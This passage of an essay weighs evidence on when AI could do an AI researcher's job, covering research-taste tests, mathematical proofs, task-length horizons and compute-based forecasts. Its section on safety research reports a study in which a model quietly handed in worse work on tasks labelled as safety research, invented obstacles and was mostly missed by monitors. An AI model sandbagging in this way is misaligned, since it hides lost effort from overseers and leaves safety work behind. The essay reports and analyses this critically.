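Models do worse when they have to judge research without running it. Anthropic built a test called TASTE from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked models which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred. The best model agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic estimates that another human researcher would agree 77% of the time.

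Nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better, so the model could be right about some of them where it disagreed with the experts. Even so, the two tests suggest that models are good at finding out what works when they can test it by experiment, and less good at recognising a worthwhile question in advance. Step 6 is much better supported for running experiments than for choosing questions.

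### An expert-level proof without a researcher's job

The strongest results of the second jump are in mathematics. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. On 6 October, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science, along with a version that a computer can check.

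The Unique Games Conjecture is about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. Suppose you want to divide the members of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Finding the best division can take impossibly long in a large network, but a fast method from the 1990s always gets at least 87.8% of the maximum number of links. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is as hard as a huge class of problems for which nobody has a fast method. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

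These results strongly support step 4, at least in mathematics. A PhD student who proved the Unique Games Conjecture would be famous, so "PhD-level" is now an understatement for this kind of work. Models passed that level a year before Aschenbrenner's deadline and before the second jump in inputs was complete.

They also weaken the connection between steps 4 and 6. If a researcher's job required little more than expert ability, we would expect a company whose models can prove such theorems to have an automated researcher already, but OpenAI doesn't plan to have one until March 2028.

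The difference is probably that mathematicians had already stated the conjecture precisely, agreed that it mattered and knew what would count as a solution. A computer could check each step of the proof, and nobody had to decide halfway through whether the project was still worth the money. In AI research, a team may not know what it is looking for, and a result on small models may disappear on large ones. So although the proof shows an extraordinary ability to answer a given question, it is weak evidence of an ability to choose which questions to research.

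In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. About 10,000 agents had found it in 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout, that is 880,000 agent-hours, or more than 400 years of full-time work for one person, but 10,000 copies of GPT-4 couldn't have found the solution in any amount of time.

Credit for the solution is in dispute, however. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster's claim that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The finished proof is the same either way, but if Buckmaster is right, people chose the approach and the agents did an enormous amount of skilled work on it. If OpenAI is right, the agents did more of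 what step 6 requires.

### Worse work on safety research

A model can also have an ability and not use it. In November 2026, OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, about GPT-6 Astra. Staff had noticed the model abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as research to make models more capable. Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when they were described as capabilities research and about 10% when described as safety research. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no difference.

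The gap was associated with Astra's ethical doubts about the work and grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI didn't find the exact cause. Some of the tasks, such as teaching a model to evade monitoring, would make many people uncomfortable. OpenAI acknowledges that an open refusal would arguably have been right in many of these cases. Astra instead handed in worse work without saying so, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

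This is a problem for step 5. A drop-in worker has to do its job or say that it won't, and an employer can't plan around a worker who quietly does a third less on certain projects. More intelligence wouldn't obviously fix this, and could make it harder to detect. It also differs from the failures in the Remote Labor Index and DAYJOB, where agents seemed to be trying and fell short.

For step 6, the damage depends on the kind of research the system is meant to do. Aschenbrenner's feedback loop needs automated researchers who make AI more capable, and Astra did that work better. OpenAI's planned researcher is also meant to work on alignment, where a hidden loss of effort could leave safety research behind while the company believes it is keeping up.

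*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure. A model whose effort depends on how someone describes the task also adds to the difficulty. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 each refused one of TasteVal's eight problems. The refusals were open, so Jaffe and Sherburn could leave that problem out and score the models on the other seven. If the models had done the work badly on purpose, their scores would have looked like poor judgement.

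## Other ways to locate the endpoint

To predict when AI will be able to do a researcher's job, a forecaster has to know where on some scale a model gains that ability. School-age labels don't identify that point, so forecasters have looked for an anchor, an independent reason to place a human-level milestone at a particular point. They have tried the length of the tasks models can complete, the computation human-level work might take, and the share of real research AI already does.

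### Tasks that take people a week

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed rating models by the length of the tasks they can do, measured by the time a skilled person needs. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve for how the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

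Suppose the curve gives an agent a 90% chance of success on 15-minute tasks, 50% on two-hour tasks and 10% on 16-hour tasks. Its time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is two hours. Its 80% horizon is only about half an hour.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works, and agents usually finish much faster. The agent's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

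Horizons have grown faster than some well-informed people expected. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The 95% range was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. In November Kinniment and colleagues published an update with much longer tasks, and Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about a working week. Horizons now double roughly every 3.6 months, down from a little over six months between 2019 and 2025.

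The table extends both rates from a 40-hour horizon in September 2026, counting a year's work as 2,000 hours.

| Horizon needed | Doublings from 40 hours | Date if doubling takes 3.6 months | Date if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work | 2.1 | April 2027 | November 2027 |
| Six months | 4.6 | January 2028 | May 2029 |
| One year | 5.6 | May 2028 | December 2029 |
| Three years | 7.2 | November 2028 | November 2030 |

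At the faster rate, models would pass a one-month horizon well before Aschenbrenner's deadline and a six-month horizon just after it. But METR's data don't show which row to use. Until this spring, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thought an "automated coder" would need an 80% horizon of three years. The group defines an automated coder as an AI good enough at coding that a leading lab would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that he cut the requirement to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

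A threefold change in the endpoint moves the date by only about six months, since it amounts to 1.6 doublings. Errors in the horizons matter even less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, which would move the date by about four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% across ErnestScribbler's analyses. Task length is attractive as an anchor because, while the trend lasts, a forecaster can be badly wrong about the endpoint and still get the year nearly right.

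The bigger danger is that no horizon on these tasks corresponds to the job. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear whether any finite horizon would, and they have started using other methods as well.

Equal multiples of task length don't necessarily mean equal increases in difficulty, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, which is reassuring for the recent trend. Nobody knows whether this holds for tasks that take people months.

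METR's tasks are also more self-contained than most work and have clearer success criteria, and METR compares the agent with someone new to the project. METR's November update included tasks that depend more on judgement. One was to design new evaluations for METR, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

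Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with what OpenAI and Google report about agents doing real work for their staff. For the best models on 1 September, the benchmarks imply an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate from its own work, so that estimate is about 12 minutes. When Naam compares the same models on both measures, the gap shrinks to a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

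A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if the factor stayed constant, real work would trail the benchmarks by a year and a half. Naam argues that the factor is growing. Some of the gap may have little to do with ability, because staff can give an agent a task that is impossible or barely explained. But an automated researcher would also get such tasks and would have to recognize them.

### How much computation a human takes

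Aschenbrenner measures progress in effective compute, so the most convenient anchor for his argument would be a number of operations. One way to get such a number is from the brain, which by a common estimate does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a person's brain does about 10²⁴ operations in the time it takes to grow up and become a researcher.

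GPT-4's training took about 20 times the computation of a human lifetime, yet GPT-4 couldn't do a researcher's job. Perhaps its algorithms were less efficient than the brain's. Or perhaps the estimate should also include evolution, since it shaped the brain a baby starts with. Counting the computation in all the nervous systems over the course of evolution gives roughly 10⁴¹ operations. The lifetime and evolution estimates are 17 OOMs apart, with GPT-4 near the lower one, and knowing more about neurons wouldn't tell us which of them training has to match.

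Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* avoids the brain by asking how much training a model needs before its writing is indistinguishable from an expert's. It starts from a formula that researchers fitted to language models in 2022:

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28.

L is the model's prediction error on text, N is its number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens it learned from. A and B are constants. E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because people's next words are never fully predictable. L − E measures how far the model's writing is from human writing.

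One way to locate the endpoint is to estimate how much text an ideal judge would need to tell whether a scientist or a model wrote a paper. Each token provides about L − E of evidence on average, so halving L − E doubles the text the judge needs to reach the same confidence. Once the judge needs more text than a paper contains, the model can write papers that pass for a scientist's. Epoch AI treats this as a sign that the model could do scientific work.

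According to the formula, a lab that divides its computation sensibly between a bigger model and more text needs 10^(1/0.34 + 1/0.28) times as much computation to cut L − E to a tenth. That is 6.5 OOMs, or a factor of about 3 million.

So the result depends heavily on how much text the judge gets. Epoch AI polled its own staff, whose 80% range was 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. By this arithmetic, that 111-fold range makes a difference of 13 OOMs in training. A second poll asked how much slower human judges are than ideal ones. The middle 70% of that distribution runs from about 10 to 290 times, and neither this range nor the token range comes from an experiment.

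Epoch AI also treats the result as a soft upper bound, because other ways to automate reasoning may take less compute than imitating human text, and it lowers the requirement to allow for this. That adjustment now looks wise, because reinforcement learning made o3 far more capable than GPT-4.5 even though o3 predicts text less well. With these adjustments and Epoch AI's projections of spending, chips and algorithms, the model gives a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030. The median is 2029, and the 10th and 90th percentiles are 2025 and 2084. Transformative AI means AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, so it is a different milestone from an automated researcher. The main inputs date from 2023, and Epoch AI warns against reading the output as its staff's overall view.

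*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* replaced Epoch AI's figures for investment and algorithms with those of forecasters from a 2022 tournament on catastrophic risks. The model still predicted transformative AI by 2070, but the forecasters themselves gave that less than a 20% chance. They presumably rejected the inference that AI able to write convincing text would also transform the economy.

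Other estimates in this style are just as wide. *A proposed method for forecasting AI* gives a central range of 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ operations and a hard upper bound of about 10⁴⁰. In the comments on *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future*, its author gives a personal estimate of about 10³², with a standard deviation of 3 OOMs. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so a second jump of 5 OOMs would reach the equivalent of 2 × 10³⁰. That is just above the bottom of the central range and 1.7 OOMs below the personal estimate.

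### Spreading the uncertainty over OOMs

In the addendum to the first chapter of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner falls back on an argument that starts from not knowing where the endpoint is. He used to doubt short timelines because it seemed unreasonable to think that this decade was special. He changed his mind when he decided that the uncertainty should be spread over orders of magnitude of effective compute rather than years.

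For example, someone in 2023 might have expected an automated researcher within 50 years, with no idea when. If they spread the probability evenly over the years, the period up to the end of 2027 gets about 10%. But suppose effective compute will grow by 15 OOMs in those 50 years, with 5 of them coming by the end of 2027 because spending is growing so fast. If they spread the probability evenly over the OOMs instead, the same period gets 33%.

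This is an improvement because, if models get better through more computation and better algorithms, a year in which a lab multiplies its effective compute by 15 should count for more than a year in which it adds a few per cent. But the forecaster still has to choose the range, and that choice strongly affects the answer. The table's last column assumes that models have now covered 3.6 of the 5 OOMs without producing an automated researcher.

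| Where the requirement might lie, in OOMs above GPT-4 | Chance that 5 OOMs reach it | Chance that the remaining 1.4 reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere from 0 to 8 | 62% | 32% |
| Anywhere from 0 to 15 | 33% | 12% |
| Anywhere from 3 to 20 | 12% | 9% |
| Around 6.7, with a standard deviation of 3 | 29% | 16% |

The first row is 5 divided by 8. In the third row, only the stretch from 3 to 5 counts, so the chance is 2/17. The last row uses the estimate of 10³² operations and assumes that an automated researcher needs as many operations as transformative AI, which is probably too pessimistic.

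Someone who finds 62% natural and someone who finds 12% natural disagree about how hard the job is, even if they agree completely about chips, spending and algorithms. Aschenbrenner's addendum contains no evidence about the job's difficulty. The method is still useful because both of them have to write down their disagreement to use it.

The last column is lower because each OOM that passes without an automated researcher rules out part of the range. With 2.5 OOMs covered instead of 3.6, the 32% would be 45%. These figures ignore what else models have done in the meantime. A model that chooses experiments better than experts is evidence that the requirement is close, so it would be odd to lower one's estimate after seeing it. The calculation also leaves out unhobbling and assumes that the requirement is a quantity of effective compute. If models lack some way of learning on the job that current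 training can't provide at any scale, no amount of effective compute would be enough.

Aschenbrenner expects the OOMs to come much more slowly after the early 2030s, so he accepts that AGI may be a long way off if this decade's growth isn't enough.

### Extending the automation seen so far

A forecaster can also measure how much of a researcher's job AI has taken over and extend the trend, instead of asking what the job requires. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's preferred method does this for coding. It starts from the uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a lab's software engineers, and assumes that the uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. In August, Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling every five months, and an uplift of 20 when an automated coder arrives. The uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings,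 or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028.

The endpoint matters less here than the starting point, on which the evidence conflicts. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in an April survey. METR's study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Starting from 4 gives a date of September 2027, and starting from 1.04 gives the spring of 2030. The three forecasters' full estimates in August had medians of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030.

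In autumn, METR assessed Anthropic's pace of progress instead of the speed of its engineers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR's staff spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewing employees and studying internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

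This figure comes closer than any other to measuring the feedback loop that Aschenbrenner predicted, but it is fragile, partly because of Anthropic's redactions. It also depends on which models are included. The benchmark index behind it gives 1.9 times for Anthropic's own models and 1.4 times when METR includes every developer's.

Any forecast of this kind also assumes that AI will take over the rest of the job as it did the part already automated. Labs hand over the easiest and most checkable work first, and OpenAI's agents still do very little high-level planning. The share of code written by AI could rise smoothly to 100% without AI doing any more of the planning.

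### Where the forecasters part

The AI Futures Project has made the boldest recent forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless labs deliberately slow down. By their definition, this is roughly AI good enough that a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers and no AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

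Their main reason is METR's assessment, from which they calculate that AI already makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Even under their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%. Several simple extrapolations support the same conclusion. Extrapolating Anthropic's figures on the share of its research tasks at each level of automation gives late 2027, and extrapolating the uplift reported by its staff gives mid-2028.

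They changed their minds quickly, which is a reason for caution. In August, one of them had a median forecast of January 2030 for an automated coder. Three months later, the whole group expected a superhuman researcher, which is harder to achieve, in 2027. If METR's true figure is closer to 1.3 than 2, they had much less reason to change their forecasts. However, their August forecasts rested on weaker evidence than a team with access to a lab's internal data could collect.

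The AI Futures Project's milestone is also looser than it sounds, because a company might prefer an all-AI staff to an all-human one and still do better by keeping some people. Jack Clark's "no-human-involved AI R&D" is a stricter milestone, and it could come later even if the project is right.

Dwarkesh Patel, who in 2025 saw learning on the job as the main obstacle, has moved much closer to Aschenbrenner's dates. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, Patel had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. Patel therefore treats progress on the expert-level problems of step 4 as evidence about steps 5 and 6. This inference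 is reasonable if the same training methods will work on research, but weaker if mathematics went first because a computer can check a proof.

The researcher Ege Erdil is less convinced. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion that Patel published two weeks later, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median of 2040 for full automation. Full automation could take that long if automated researchers needed far more computing power for their experiments than labs have, or if a few kinds of work remained hard to automate long after the rest. It is also a more demanding milestone than the AI Futures Project's. Even so, Erdil does not dismiss Aschenbrenner's view, since a 20% chance of something so drastic within about two years is substantial.

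The Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered a different question, which may partly explain why it looks far more sceptical. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) said 2047. These dates depend on the last occupation in which AI reaches that level, and AI research might be among the first. The panel also answered in April and May, before most of this year's results in mathematics and before METR's report on Anthropic.

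Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan doubt that these milestones are the right thing to watch. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they take the automation of AI research seriously and expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that people and organisations will set the pace of AI's effects. They also see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. That gap matters for steps 5 and 6 because a researcher's job contains both kinds of task. It would also explain how a model could prove the Unique Games Conjecture and still fail to design an evaluation that METR could use.

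Both camps thus draw their best evidence from METR's work. The AI Futures Project relies on its finding that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor welcomed METR's move towards more creative tasks and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them. The two findings are compatible, and they lead to different dates only because the camps disagree about how much of AI research a lab can turn into well-specified tasks. Someone who thinks a lab can do this for nearly all of it will expect the next few doublings of the horizon to deal with the judgement tasks, while someone who thinks most of the job is choosing what to specify will think models could reach a one-year horizon and still be unable to do a researcher's work.
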